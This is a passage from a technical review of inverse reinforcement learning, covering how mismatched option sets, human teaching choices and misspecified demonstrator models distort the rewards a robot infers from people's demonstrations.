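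They sorted the possible mismatches by whether the person had access to the best option on either list and by how the two lists overlap. They left out cases in which the person picks something that isn't on the robot's list, because the robot can then detect that its list is wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour.

| Class | Is the best option on the person's list? | The robot's list | Average regret |
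|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Omits some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Omits some and adds others | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds options the person didn't have | 0.23 |
| B3 | No | Omits some and adds others | 2.06 |

Class B1 cannot occur, because a robot's list that includes a best option the person lacked must contain an added option. *Regret* is the true return that the robot loses by learning from the wrong list instead of the right one. It is negative if the wrong list leads to a higher true return.

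The regrets come from simulations on four 20 × 20 grids containing patches of lava and a goal in one corner. The robot knew the reward for the goal but had to infer the rewards for lava and for each time step. For each class and grid, Freedman and colleagues drew six random pairs of lists, one for the person and one for the robot, from the demonstrations that would be optimal under at least one possible reward. The simulated person gave the best demonstration on their list, and the robot applied the Boltzmann formula to its list.

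The median regret was zero in every class, so at least half of the mismatches did no harm. The averages for A1, A2 and A3 are also too close to zero to matter, given standard deviations of about 0.5 or 0.6 over 24 runs. The large average for B3 comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7.

Such disasters occur when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose a person knows only two bad routes, worth 0 and −1, and takes the better one. If the robot's list contains routes worth 3, 2 and 0, the person seems to have rejected two better routes, so the robot infers the reverse of the person's true preferences. In one of the simulations, the robot concluded from such a choice that the person wanted long trips through lava. If the robot's list also includes the route worth −1, as it would in class B2, the robot has at least one correct comparison to learn from.

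That protection requires the person to have at least two options. A person who knows only exit A, when exit B is better, belongs to class B2, but the robot's only comparison is between A and B, and it wrongly concludes that A is better.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that a wrong list has zero expected regret under two conditions. The person must make the same choice from either list, and any two lists must be just as likely to occur with the person's and the robot's swapped. Suppose the person can choose from A, B and C, the robot's list has only A and B, and the person picks A. If they swap lists, the person still picks A, and the correct and incorrect inferences swap too. The robot gains in one case what it loses in the other, so its average regret is zero. In practice, however, the robot's list may usually be the longer one, because people often overlook options that a designer would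 list and seldom have many that the designer has missed.

One test used a more realistic mismatch, in which the simulated person considered only demonstrations that ended at the goal, since people may take "goal" to mean the place to stop. The best behaviour on this grid was to avoid the lava and never reach the goal, but the person gave a long demonstration that passed through lava. The resulting regret was 0.67. This is a single case on a grid that the researchers designed to show the problem, but it doesn't rely on randomly drawn lists.

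They suggest that designers should err towards a long list, which makes class B3 less likely. A long list also includes more options that the person never considered, such as exit B, and a Boltzmann learner treats each one as rejected. Following the advice therefore leads to frequent small errors but fewer severe ones. The simulations support this tradeoff for random lists on small grids, but they do not measure how often real people fall into each class.

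### How people choose what to demonstrate

Gaps also depend on which demonstrations people decide to give. To isolate this decision, Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, asked 80 people online to teach a simulated robot to cross a map. When a person clicked on a starting square, the program drew the best path from there, so nobody could make a mistake in the path. People decided only where demonstrations should start and, in two of the four tasks, how many to give.

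The robot learned by IRL, on the assumption that every demonstrated action was optimal. Each action therefore ruled out the reward weights under which some other action would have been better. The researchers measured the remaining uncertainty by drawing weights at random and calculating the share that still fitted the demonstrations. They also wrote an algorithm that repeatedly picks whichever demonstration rules out the most weights.

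The algorithm favoured starting squares where two routes were nearly tied, because choices there are more informative. In the cup task, going around the laptop on the original table proves only that the penalty w is at least 1.71. On the table with a longer detour, where going around returns 3.85, the same choice proves that w is at least 3.25. For a person whose penalty is 4, the longer detour is closer to a tie and narrows the range more. To perform similarly, the robot needed about 16 times as many demonstrations from random starting squares as from the algorithm's choices in the first two tasks below, and about eight times as many in the other two.

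Half of the people were told only to choose the most informative paths. The other half were also told that a path is more informative if it shows all types of terrain and if other routes from nearby are also good options. Each task had ten people in each group.

| Task | Optimal teachers, unguided | Optimal teachers, guided | Weights left, unguided | Weights left, guided | Weights left, algorithm |
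|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terrains cost the same | 3 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Dark terrain costs ten times as much | 0 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 |
| Two equal treasures | 2 | 6 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 |
| One treasure worth twice the other | 0 | 3 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 |

Only five of the 40 unguided people taught optimally, compared with 17 of the 40 guided ones. Guidance reduced the average uncertainty in every task, but with such small groups, the reported t-tests were significant at the 5 per cent level only for the task that penalised dark terrain. Even guided teachers' demonstrations were consistent with far more reward functions than the algorithm's were. Some assumed that the longest path was the most informative, and others started too close to the goal or stopped after too few demonstrations.

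These people knew that they were teaching, were offered $4 for being the best teacher, and could not make a wrong move. People who are just doing a task have no reason to seek out near-ties. The advice to look for near-ties also works best for a perfect demonstrator. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a person takes the better of two routes that differ by 0.1 only 52 per cent of the time. Near-ties are still the best place to learn where a person's preference changes, but the learner has to observe many trips.

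In *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Sena and Howard (2019) measured gaps in the demonstrations that people with no background in robotics gave to physical robots. The robots did not use IRL but generated new movements from a statistical model fitted to the demonstrated ones, so the results show how people teach, not how well a robot infers what they want.

They called a situation an *undemonstrated state* if nobody had demonstrated it and the robot still could not handle it after the teaching. A demonstration was *ambiguous* if it added little or nothing to what the robot could do, usually because it resembled an earlier one. *Teaching efficiency* was the share of situations the robot could handle, divided by the number of demonstrations.

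In the first experiment, 30 people guided a small robot through a maze, trying to teach it to succeed from anywhere in a starting zone. Without feedback, they tended to give too few demonstrations, and only seven achieved reasonably good results. In another condition, a screen showed the paths the robot would now take from 140 starting points and which of them would succeed. Median efficiency was 13.4 per cent with this feedback and 7.6 per cent without it. This is an increase of about 76 per cent; the improvement of about 180 per cent that Sena and Howard report is the ratio of the two efficiencies. Adding rules about where to demonstrate next made no significant further difference.

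The second experiment took place at a plant nursery, where 36 workers taught a robot arm to pick plants from a tray with 100 positions. Each worker had three sessions of up to 15 minutes. The four groups of nine differed in the feedback they received.

| Feedback | Average efficiency | Ambiguous demonstrations | Undemonstrated states |
|---|---|---|---|
| None until the session ended | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
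| The robot repeated the last demonstration | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| The robot tried the four corners and the centre | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |
| The robot tried positions the worker chose | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |

Workers who saw the robot try five well-spaced positions after every demonstration were roughly 70 per cent more efficient than the average of the other groups, and they gave almost no ambiguous demonstrations. Workers who chose the test positions themselves gained much less, which suggests that novices don't know where to look for gaps.

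But the group with the highest efficiency also left the most undemonstrated states. Each attempt by the robot took about 25 seconds, so five attempts took over two minutes, and a 15-minute session had room for seven rounds at most. The workers may have run out of time, or stopped early because the robot seemed to be doing well. Giving fewer demonstrations can raise efficiency while lowering coverage. A designer who wants to close gaps should look at the share of situations the robot can handle.

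Repetition would cause a further problem in IRL. An ambiguous demonstration wasted a nursery worker's time but did the robot little harm. A Boltzmann learner that sees the same route again counts it as more evidence against every route it hasn't seen, just as the estimated gap between the exits grew from 0.7 after two trips to 2.1 after 20. A teacher who repeats an easy demonstration to be helpful may therefore lead the robot to assign lower reward to everything else.

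### All the rewards that fit

Theorists have tried to work out how much data it would take to fill the gaps. They often avoid the problem of choosing a single reward by looking for all the rewards that fit, which they call the *feasible reward set*. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the set of rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal in every state. Leaving out the time step, each of these rewards has the form

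r(s, a) = V(s) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) − A(s, a),

where V(s) is the return the expert can expect from state s, and A(s, a) is how much worse action a is than the expert's action. A is zero for actions the expert takes and zero or more for all others. Any choice of V and A that respects this condition gives a feasible reward, provided it stays within the allowed range. The freedom in V is potential shaping. The freedom in A is the reason a person who always goes around the laptop may mind it slightly or enormously.

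For example, a visit to the dentist is unpleasant, with a reward of −3, but it leads to healthy teeth, worth 10. Staying at home has a reward of 0 and leads to bad teeth, worth 0. The visit returns 7, so V is 7 at the start, and the formula gives the correct reward for the visit, 7 − 10 = −3. For staying at home, it gives 7 − 0 − A, which equals the true reward of 0 if A is 7. This calculation requires knowing where staying at home leads. If it also led to healthy teeth, A would have to be −3, which violates the condition, because staying at home would then return 3 more than the visit.

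Estimating the feasible set therefore requires data about actions the expert never takes. Metelli and colleagues assume a generous setting in which the learner can ask about any state, action and time step and see where the action leads. In their main theorem the learner even knows the expert's policy beforehand. They prove that, in the hardest problems, the number of samples must still be at least of the order of

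(H³ × S × A / ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S).

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of time steps, ε is the permitted error in the rewards and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. If the transition probabilities don't change over time, H² replaces H³. Sampling every combination equally often matches the bound, apart from logarithmic factors.

The proof uses a state in which the expert always takes the same action. Every action leads to one of two outcomes with even odds, except for one untaken action that makes the first outcome slightly more likely. Since the expert didn't take that action, the first outcome cannot be much better than the second. The learner can't conclude this until it has found that action, which requires sampling every action many times.

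For a table with 100 squares, four moves, 20 time steps and unchanging transition probabilities, the bound is about 680,000 samples in the hardest case. This assumes rewards between −1 and 1, an error of 0.1 and a δ of 1/32. A robot that already knows how its arm moves needs none of these samples, because they are used only to learn where actions lead. The bound is more relevant to medicine or driving, where nobody knows the transition probabilities exactly.

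Near-ties between actions are also a problem when the reward depends only on the state, because an arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities can then cause a large error in the feasible set. Metelli and colleagues show this with an example like the following. Suppose the expert's action leads to outcome X slightly more than half the time and to Y otherwise, while the alternative gives even odds of X and Y. The expert's choice shows that X is at least as good as Y, but a learner that estimates the probability of X under the expert's action at slightly below one half will conclude the opposite.

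### Learning from recordings alone

Most learners have a fixed set of recordings and cannot ask for more. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) first relaxes the definition of the feasible set for this case. The new definition requires the expert's policy to be optimal only from the actual starting states, so what the expert would do in states the expert never reaches no longer matters.

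This removes only part of the difficulty, because the learner still has to compare the expert's actions with the alternatives in the states the expert visits. If the recordings never show where an alternative leads, even unlimited data of the same kind cannot determine the feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues therefore look for two sets that the data can determine, one contained in the true feasible set and one that contains it. The smaller set consists of the rewards that fit under every choice of transition probabilities consistent with the recordings, and the larger set consists of those that fit under at least one.

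When the data contain only the expert's demonstrations, the smaller set is very restricted. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, in every state a deterministic expert visits, each reward function in this set gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action. This is because the learner cannot rule out that an untaken action leads to the same place as the expert's action, in which case the two would differ only in their immediate rewards.

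In the dentist example, the true reward is −3 for the visit and 0 for staying at home, so it cannot be in the smaller set. The learner has never seen anyone stay at home and can't rule out that their teeth would have been fine. The set does include a reward of 1 for sitting in the dentist's chair and 0 for everything else, including healthy teeth. The learner can therefore use the recordings to confirm only rewards under which the patient never accepts something unpleasant now for a benefit later. Lazzati and colleagues observe that this brings IRL close to behaviour cloning and gives it the same limitations.

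Data from less skilled people can help, even if it shows bad decisions, because the learner uses it only to find out where actions lead. If other recordings show that people who stay at home get bad teeth, the smaller set then also includes the true reward.

More expert data can fill in states that the expert visits rarely. If the expert passes through a state on one trip in 100, it takes about 300 trips to have a 95 per cent chance of recording it at least once. But more trips won't show the result of an action that the expert never takes.

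With a limited number of recordings, the estimated sets could be wrong. One of Lazzati and colleagues' algorithms therefore shrinks the smaller set and enlarges the larger one until, with high probability, the true feasible set lies between them. A designer can then test a proposed reward and learn whether it fits, doesn't fit, or can't be judged from the available data.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* that the transition data need to cover only the state-action pairs that the expert visits. Their method first estimates the transition probabilities from recorded data, then searches for the reward that makes the expert's actions most probable, using soft values like those in maximum causal entropy. It penalizes actions whose results are uncertain, so that the learned policy stays close to what the data cover.

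The guarantee concerns how well the learned reward predicts the expert's behaviour. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities matter more at state-action pairs the expert visits often, and errors at pairs the expert never visits do not affect the bound. With enough data on the pairs the expert does visit, the learned reward makes the expert's behaviour almost as probable as the best reward in the designer's chosen family would. Zeng and colleagues report that the method outperformed earlier ones in simulated robot-control tasks, especially with few expert demonstrations.

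The two results do not conflict, because predicting the expert is easier than identifying the feasible rewards. A reward for sitting in the dentist's chair predicts the patient's visits as well as the true reward does, so a learner can achieve a nearly perfect likelihood without knowing which reward is right.

The penalty for uncertainty also accounts for some of the expert's behaviour that the learner would otherwise attribute to the reward. If the learner put a penalty of 2 on the unrecorded exit B, the 20 trips through exit A would imply a dislike of exit B worth about 1.0 in reward instead of 2.1, while the prediction would hardly change. The designer chooses the size of the penalty, so it is not evidence about the expert.

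The coverage condition is also harder to meet than it sounds if the expert follows the Boltzmann model. Such an expert takes every available action with some probability, so the state-action pairs they visit include every action in every state they reach. The learner would then need data on the expert's rare mistakes as well as their usual choices, and those data would show where the less usual actions lead. The expert Lazzati and colleagues describe never makes a mistake and so never provides this information.

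Covering the expert's usual states and actions may therefore be enough for a robot that only has to imitate the expert in the same setting, but it is not enough if the setting changes. Suppose a new toothpaste keeps teeth healthy without any dental visits. A robot with the true reward would advise the patient to stay at home, while one that had learned a reward for sitting in the dentist's chair would keep booking appointments.

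## How a wrong demonstrator model produces a wrong reward

A demonstrator model is *misspecified* if it differs from how the person really behaves. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define this as a difference between two functions, f and g. For each possible reward, f gives the behaviour that the learner expects, and g gives the behaviour that the person would actually produce. The learner observes g(R\*), where R\* is the person's true reward, and returns a reward R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R\*). The definition assumes that the learner has enough data to know the person's behaviour exactly, so more demonstrations would not remove an error in R_h.

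Suppose a person's penalty w for passing over the laptop is 4. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, this person would go around the laptop on 91 per cent of trips. But their hand sometimes slips, so they go around on only 80 per cent. The learner infers the penalty at which its model predicts 80 per cent, which is 1.71 + ln(80/20), or 3.10, instead of 4. A habit, a wrongly set β or an option the person never considered would also make f differ from g.

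### Three ways to measure the harm

The simplest measure of the error is the distance between the inferred and true reward parameters, which is 4 − 3.10 = 0.90 in this example. This distance can mislead because it doesn't measure whether the two parameters favour the same route. Penalties of 1.6 and 1.8 are close, but the routes tie at 1.71, so 1.6 favours going across and 1.8 favours going around. Penalties of 4 and 400 are far apart, but both favour going around.

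Another measure is whether the two rewards rank the possible policies in the same order. Penalties of 3.10 and 4 both rank going around above going across, so by this measure the slips did no harm on the original table.

The measure most relevant in practice is the return a robot loses by optimising the inferred reward in a new setting. On the table with the longer detour, going around returns 3.85. A robot with the inferred penalty calculates a return of 7.1 − 3.10 = 4.00 for going across, so it carries the coffee over the laptop. The person's true return from that route is 3.1, which is 0.75 less than from going around.

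Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, compare rewards by the distance between their parameters. They note that the loss in an unknown setting can't be bounded, because some settings amplify even a small difference between two rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that the distance can be huge between two rewards that rank all policies the same way, and tiny between two that rank them in reverse. For example, multiplying a reward by 1,000 can move it far from the original without changing the ranking, while a very small reward is close to its negative, which reverses the ranking.

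They use a distance called STARC instead. To compute it, they replace each reward with the smallest version they can reach by potential shaping and by shifting reward between outcomes, scale each result to a length of 1, and halve the distance between the two. A STARC distance of 0 means the two rewards order all policies identically, and a distance of 1 means they order them in reverse. Any reward that ranks some policies above others is 0.5 away from a reward that ranks them all equally. The distance also limits how much true return a robot can lose by switching to a policy that the inferred reward ranks at least as high as its old one. As a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, that loss is at most a constant times the distance.

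### A small change in behaviour and a large error

Hong and colleagues ask how wrong the inferred parameters can be when the model is nearly right about behaviour. They measure the mismatch in behaviour by relative entropy, also called the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

D = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a)),

where p(a) is the true probability of action a and q(a) is the probability under the model. The divergence is zero if the two agree exactly. For the person who goes around on 80 per cent of trips instead of the predicted 91, it is 0.054.

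Their first result shows that in tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as choosing how far to keep the cup from the laptop, a slightly wrong demonstrator model can lead to a very wrong inferred reward. Hong and colleagues prove that for any assumed model, any set of recordings and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a demonstrator who stays within that limit in every state and under every possible reward, yet whose true parameters are far from the inferred ones. The squared distance between the two is more than half of the largest squared distance between any two candidates. Each recorded action is the one with the highest probability density under the person's true behaviour, so the proof does not rely on unlucky data in the usual sense.

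To build this demonstrator from the recordings, the proof picks a true reward far from the one the learner will infer. Under that reward alone, it raises the person's probability density in a very narrow window around each recorded action. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, a person chooses a position between 0 and 1 and really prefers positions near 0, but in a window around 1 their probability density is a billion times what the model predicts. If the only recorded choice is at 1, the learner concludes that the person prefers 1.

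A high density in a narrow window is still a low probability. With a factor of a billion, the divergence stays below 0.01 only if the window is so narrow that the person chooses a position inside it at most about once in 2,000 times. The error in the theorem is therefore possible, but it requires very unusual recordings. Hong and colleagues also think such a case is unlikely in practice.

### When the error stays in proportion

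Their second result gives conditions under which a better model of behaviour guarantees a better reward. The main condition is *strong log-concavity*. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameter θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least some positive number c. The same c must work for every action in every state. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data single out one best set of parameters. They then prove that

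expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

where the average runs over the states that the person visits.

To see why the bound holds, suppose the data is unlimited. The learner then picks the θ that maximises L(θ), the average log-probability that the assumed model gives to the person's choices. Because of the curvature, L is lower at the true parameter θ\* than at the learner's θ by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them. No model can have a higher average log-probability than the true choice probabilities do, and at θ\* the assumed model falls below that maximum by exactly the divergence. The difference in L is therefore at most the divergence, so the squared distance is at most 2/c times the divergence.

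In the cup example, the size of c depends on which penalties the designer allows. The curvature of the log-probability is p × (1 − p), where p is the model's probability of going around, and c is the smallest value this takes over the allowed penalties. If w can be anything from 0 to 5, c is 0.035, at w = 5. The squared error in w is then at most (2/0.035) × 0.054, or about 3.1, so the error is at most 1.8. The actual error was 0.90. If w can be as high as 10, c falls to 0.00025 and the bound allows an error of 21, which is more than the whole range. At such high penalties the model predicts that the person almost always goes around, so its predictions hardly change as w increases.

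For a single choice with one feature and β = 1, the Boltzmann log-probability is the option's return minus ln Z, as in maximum-entropy IRL. The return is linear in θ, so all the curvature comes from ln Z. That curvature equals the variance of the feature across the options, weighted by their probabilities. If every option has the same feature value, the variance and c are both zero, and the bound is infinite.

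Suppose a person doesn't mind the laptop, so they should take each of two otherwise equal routes half the time. But they are right-handed, and out of habit they take the right-hand route on 55 per cent of trips. The learner doesn't model this habit, and fits the person's choices using the number of squares of each route that lie above the laptop.

| How much less of the laptop the right-hand route crosses | Inferred penalty per square |
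|---|---|
| 1 square | 0.2 |
| 0.1 square | 2 |
| 0.01 square | 20 |
| No difference | Any value fits equally well |

The divergence between the person's behaviour and a correct prediction of 50 per cent is 0.005 in every row, but the error in the reward grows because the demonstrations contain less and less information about the laptop. Hong and colleagues' guarantee therefore requires informative demonstrations, which a teacher who always works on a clear table does not provide.

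The condition covers every state, so c is zero if there is even one state where the options don't differ. But the short argument above depends only on the average curvature over the recorded choices, so a few uninformative choices would do little harm if the others were informative.

Log-concavity can also fail when the data are informative. In a small grid example from Hong and colleagues, going up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ, and is the best action only if θ is below 4 or above 6. Seeing someone go up therefore supports two separate ranges of θ, and the log-probability has two peaks. This can happen whenever an action leads to a later choice between prizes, which is common in tasks with several steps. Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for leaving open whether log-concavity normally holds.

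Hong and colleagues also show that when the person has a wrong idea of where actions lead, or discounts later rewards too heavily, the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the mistake. But the constants are very large. With five actions, a highest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 for the model and 0.97 for the person, their formula allows a divergence of up to 500. That would mean the person's actions were typically e^500 times more probable than the model predicted. So although the error shrinks to zero with the mistake, the formulas don't rule out a large error from a small mistake.

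### Tests on grids and with a lunar lander

Hong and colleagues ran simulations to see whether ordinary biases cause errors as bad as their first theorem allows. In the first set, an agent crosses an 8 × 4 grid with a distant goal worth 3, a nearer waypoint worth 1, and patches of lava worth 0. On 30 per cent of moves, the agent moves in a direction it did not choose. The learner knows everything except the value of the goal.

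Some simulated people underestimated the chance of an unintended move. They headed for the goal even when the waypoint was the safer choice, which can lead a learner that doesn't account for this bias to overestimate the goal's value. Others were too impatient and stopped at the waypoint, which can lead the learner to underestimate it. In all three layouts, a small divergence came with a small error in the inferred value, and the error grew less than proportionally as the divergence rose.

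The second set used Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land on a pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position. The simulated players either misjudged the thrusters' power or had not finished learning the game. The results followed the same pattern.

For the test with real people, Hong and colleagues recorded ten players and trained a policy to copy their pooled actions. This cloned policy tended to crash before it moved far enough sideways, because the players did not properly account for gravity. The researchers then gave the learner a series of models that mixed the cloned policy with a near-optimal one. As the cloned policy's share rose, both the divergence and the error in the inferred pad position fell.

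This is encouraging but limited evidence about people. The test used one cloned policy to represent all ten players, so it did not include differences between them or anything the cloning missed. The learner's models also approached the cloned policy along a straight path that ended at exactly the right answer. A researcher who builds a model from psychological theory has no such path, and could improve the predictions in most states while making them worse in the few that matter for the reward. Finally, the learner had only one unknown number to infer, which leaves fewer ways to be wrong than a reward with many unknown weights.

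### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

In 2023, Skalse and Abate instead asked which kinds of misspecification still lead to an inferred reward with exactly the same best policies as the true reward, and which lead to one that ranks all policies in exactly the same order. They call a model *robust* to a type of misspecification if the chosen property holds for every possible true reward.

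| Learner's assumption | Best policies are right if the person… | Whole ordering is right if the person… |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | behaves exactly as assumed | has no such guarantee, even when optimal |
| Boltzmann, action-value version | takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | follows the same model with a different β |
| Maximum causal entropy | meets a condition with no simple description | follows the same model with a different amount of noise |

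The assumption of optimality fails most easily because it treats the observed actions as the best ones. If they are not, the inferred reward must have the wrong best policies. With the Boltzmann model, the inferred best policies are right as long as the most frequent action in each state is the best one. With maximum causal entropy, they can be wrong even then, because the model can predict that people will often choose a worse action if it keeps more options open.

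The difference between the last two columns matters when the setting changes. Suppose three routes are worth 3, 2 and 0, and a person takes them on 50, 10 and 40 per cent of trips. A Boltzmann learner correctly infers that the first route is best, but it also infers that the third is better than the second, by ln(40/10) = 1.39 if β = 1. If roadworks close the first route, a robot using these inferred rewards will choose the third route, worth 0, instead of the second, worth 2.

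A learner that ranks the three routes correctly can still rank policies wrongly, because a policy can choose at random between routes. If the learner estimates the values as 3, 2.5 and 0, it will rank the middle route above a policy that takes the best route 70 per cent of the time and the worst one otherwise. That policy's true average return is 2.1, which is higher than the middle route's true value. To rank all policies correctly, the learner must get the gaps between the routes' values in the right proportion. A wrong β does no harm here because it changes all the gaps by the same factor.

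If the learner uses the wrong discount factor or the wrong transition probabilities, none of the three models guarantees that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate prove this for a wrong discount factor with any model that predicts the same behaviour for rewards that differ only by potential shaping. The same holds for wrong transition probabilities with any model that predicts the same behaviour for rewards that differ only by shifting reward between outcomes. Almost any sensible model meets both conditions, since neither change affects how good a policy is.

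The result about discounting is a problem because designers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and studies of how quickly people discount future rewards give widely varying estimates. In their longer treatment, Skalse and Abate add that much research on behaviour supports *hyperbolic* discounting. People who discount this way are most impatient about short delays, so no single discount factor describes them.

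### Almost the right discount factor or dynamics

Skalse and Abate's 2023 analysis classified a reward as either right or wrong, so it could not distinguish a small error from a large one. They thought at the time that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ordering. Their 2024 paper, which measures errors by STARC distance, shows that this is not guaranteed.

Skalse and Abate (2024) call a model of the demonstrator ε-robust to a type of misspecification if the inferred reward is always within a distance ε of the true one. The same bound must hold when the model is correct, and the model must be able to explain any behaviour that the person might produce. They prove that if the learner's discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the standard models are not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. For the discount factor, the only exception is a task in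 which actions have no effect on what happens next.

The following case, which adapts one of Skalse and Abate's examples, shows how this can happen. A person moves a robot arm over a grid. They believe that the arm is unsteady, so that the command "right" moves it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal odds, and likewise for the other directions. In fact, the arm always goes straight. Compare two possible rewards for its movements:

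| Actual movement | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

To the person, "right" has an expected reward of 1 under either reward function, because the average of −1, 2 and 2 is also 1. "Left" is worth −1 and the other two commands are worth 0, so the person behaves identically under both. A learner that assumes the person knows the arm is steady will infer that moving straight right is good, but if the true reward is B, that movement is the worst thing the arm can do. The inferred reward then orders the policies in reverse, even though the learner has correctly described the arm and the person's decision rule and is wrong only about what the person believes.

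The same thing can happen with a very small mistake if the rewards are large enough. Suppose the person believes that an action causes a slip 11 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent. If a slip earns 179 and no slip earns −21, the person expects an average reward of 0.11 × 179 − 0.89 × 21 = 1. The true average is 0.10 × 179 − 0.90 × 21 = −1, so an error of one percentage point makes a bad action look good to the person.

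A slightly wrong discount factor can cause similar errors through potential shaping. In the two-state version of the cup task, the reward shaped with a potential of 120 made delivery the better choice at a discount factor of 0.9, but waiting for ever was better at 0.89. A learner whose discount factor is off by 0.01 can therefore confuse two rewards that lead to quite different choices.

Skalse and Abate also prove that small changes in the behaviour itself can reverse the inferred reward. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, someone who values route A 0.01 above route B takes A on 50.25 per cent of trips, while someone who values B 0.01 above A takes it on 49.75 per cent. Their preferences are opposite, so the STARC distance between their rewards is 1, but a shift of half a percentage point in behaviour is enough for one reward to be mistaken for the other. Excluding very small rewards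 does not solve the problem, because potential shaping can make a reward large while leaving the preference between the routes just as weak.

These examples are less alarming than the distances suggest. STARC measures a loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, and someone who values two routes 0.01 apart loses at most 0.01 if the robot picks the wrong one. The slip example needs large rewards that nearly cancel, and few people would value slipping while carrying coffee at 179. If the designer knows that every reward lies between −10 and 10, an error of one percentage point in the chance of a slip can change an action's expected immediate reward by at most 0.2. Skalse and Abate recognise that restricting the possible rewards could remove the worst cases, but it is difficult to do this without also excluding the true reward.

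### Irrational people can be more informative

Imperfect behaviour can still reveal what a person wants. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people who were impatient, too optimistic, averse to losses, or biased in other ways. They represented each bias as a change to the equation an optimal planner would use, and varied the strength of the bias. They computed the exact posterior over the possible rewards and measured its log loss on the true reward (lower is better).

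Chan and colleagues first told the learner exactly how each person was biased, and tested it on 20 randomly generated tasks with 64 possible rewards each. With 30 recorded actions, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the learner did better than it could with a perfectly rational person. A rational person is therefore not always the best teacher, although the comparison favours the biases because it uses the best strength for each one. Many other strengths made the inference worse.

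In a grid with a hole and two prizes, a rational person always walks around the hole to the larger prize, which is worth 4, whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing. Their route therefore doesn't reveal which. A *myopic* person, who plans only five steps ahead, goes to the smaller prize if it is worth 1 and to the larger one if it is worth nothing, so their route reveals the smaller prize's value.

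The advantage disappears if the learner doesn't know about the myopia. Suppose the far prize is worth 4 and the near one is worth 1, but the learner initially considers the near one equally likely to be worth 0, 1, 2 or 3. The myopic person goes to the near prize because the far one is beyond their planning horizon. For simplicity, there is no discounting or cost of moving, and the Boltzmann learner uses β = 1.

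| Person | Learner's assumption | Probability given to the true value | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Rational | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Myopic | Myopic | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| Myopic | Boltzmann | 0.10 | 2.26 |

After the rational person's trip, the learner still gives the true value a probability of one in four. A learner that knows about the myopia can rule out a value of 0. The Boltzmann learner assumes the person compared both prizes, so it concludes the near one is probably worth almost as much as the far one. This makes it less accurate than if it had ignored the demonstration. After three identical trips, it would give the true value a probability of 0.005.

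Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. A learner that assumed the Boltzmann model for every biased person inferred rewards far less accurately than one that knew the person's bias, and in some cases it would have done better to keep its prior. An approximate model of the bias often recovered much of the lost accuracy. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did better than one that assumed the Boltzmann model, and so did a learner that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness.

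They also simulated a driver merging into a lane between two slower cars, where the driver had one of four possible weights on keeping up speed. The driver planned three, five or seven time steps ahead, and the learner knew which.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true weights (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.38 | 0.350 |

With four equally likely weights, a learner that has seen no demonstrations has a log loss of 1.39, so the most far-sighted driver revealed almost nothing. That driver merged between the cars whatever the weight on speed. The more short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake when the weight was high enough and merged otherwise. The similarity figures come from a separate method that started its search at the true weights, so they measure how well the demonstrations keep the search near those weights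 more than how easily a learner would find them.

All of these people were simulated, and each had only one bias, which fitted the equation. Chan and colleagues suggest that people might learn to act short-sightedly when they teach a robot, but did not test whether anyone can do this reliably.

### A driver who overlooks the ice

Some departures from the Boltzmann model come from what a person notices rather than how they choose. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulates a driver who plans perfectly but considers only some of the objects on the road. The driver weighs how much each set of objects would improve the plan against a mental penalty of 1 per object. A *bias* term makes some types of object easier or harder to notice. The driver chooses a set of objects at the start of the trip, then takes the route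 that would be best if the road contained only those objects.

In their example, the reward is 100 for reaching the destination, -10 for hitting a traffic cone, and -100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. On ice, the car slips to the left or right with a total probability of 0.4. A driver who notices everything steers around both patches of ice. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice drives over the first patch and avoids the second. A driver with a strong bias drives over both and may slide into a parked car.

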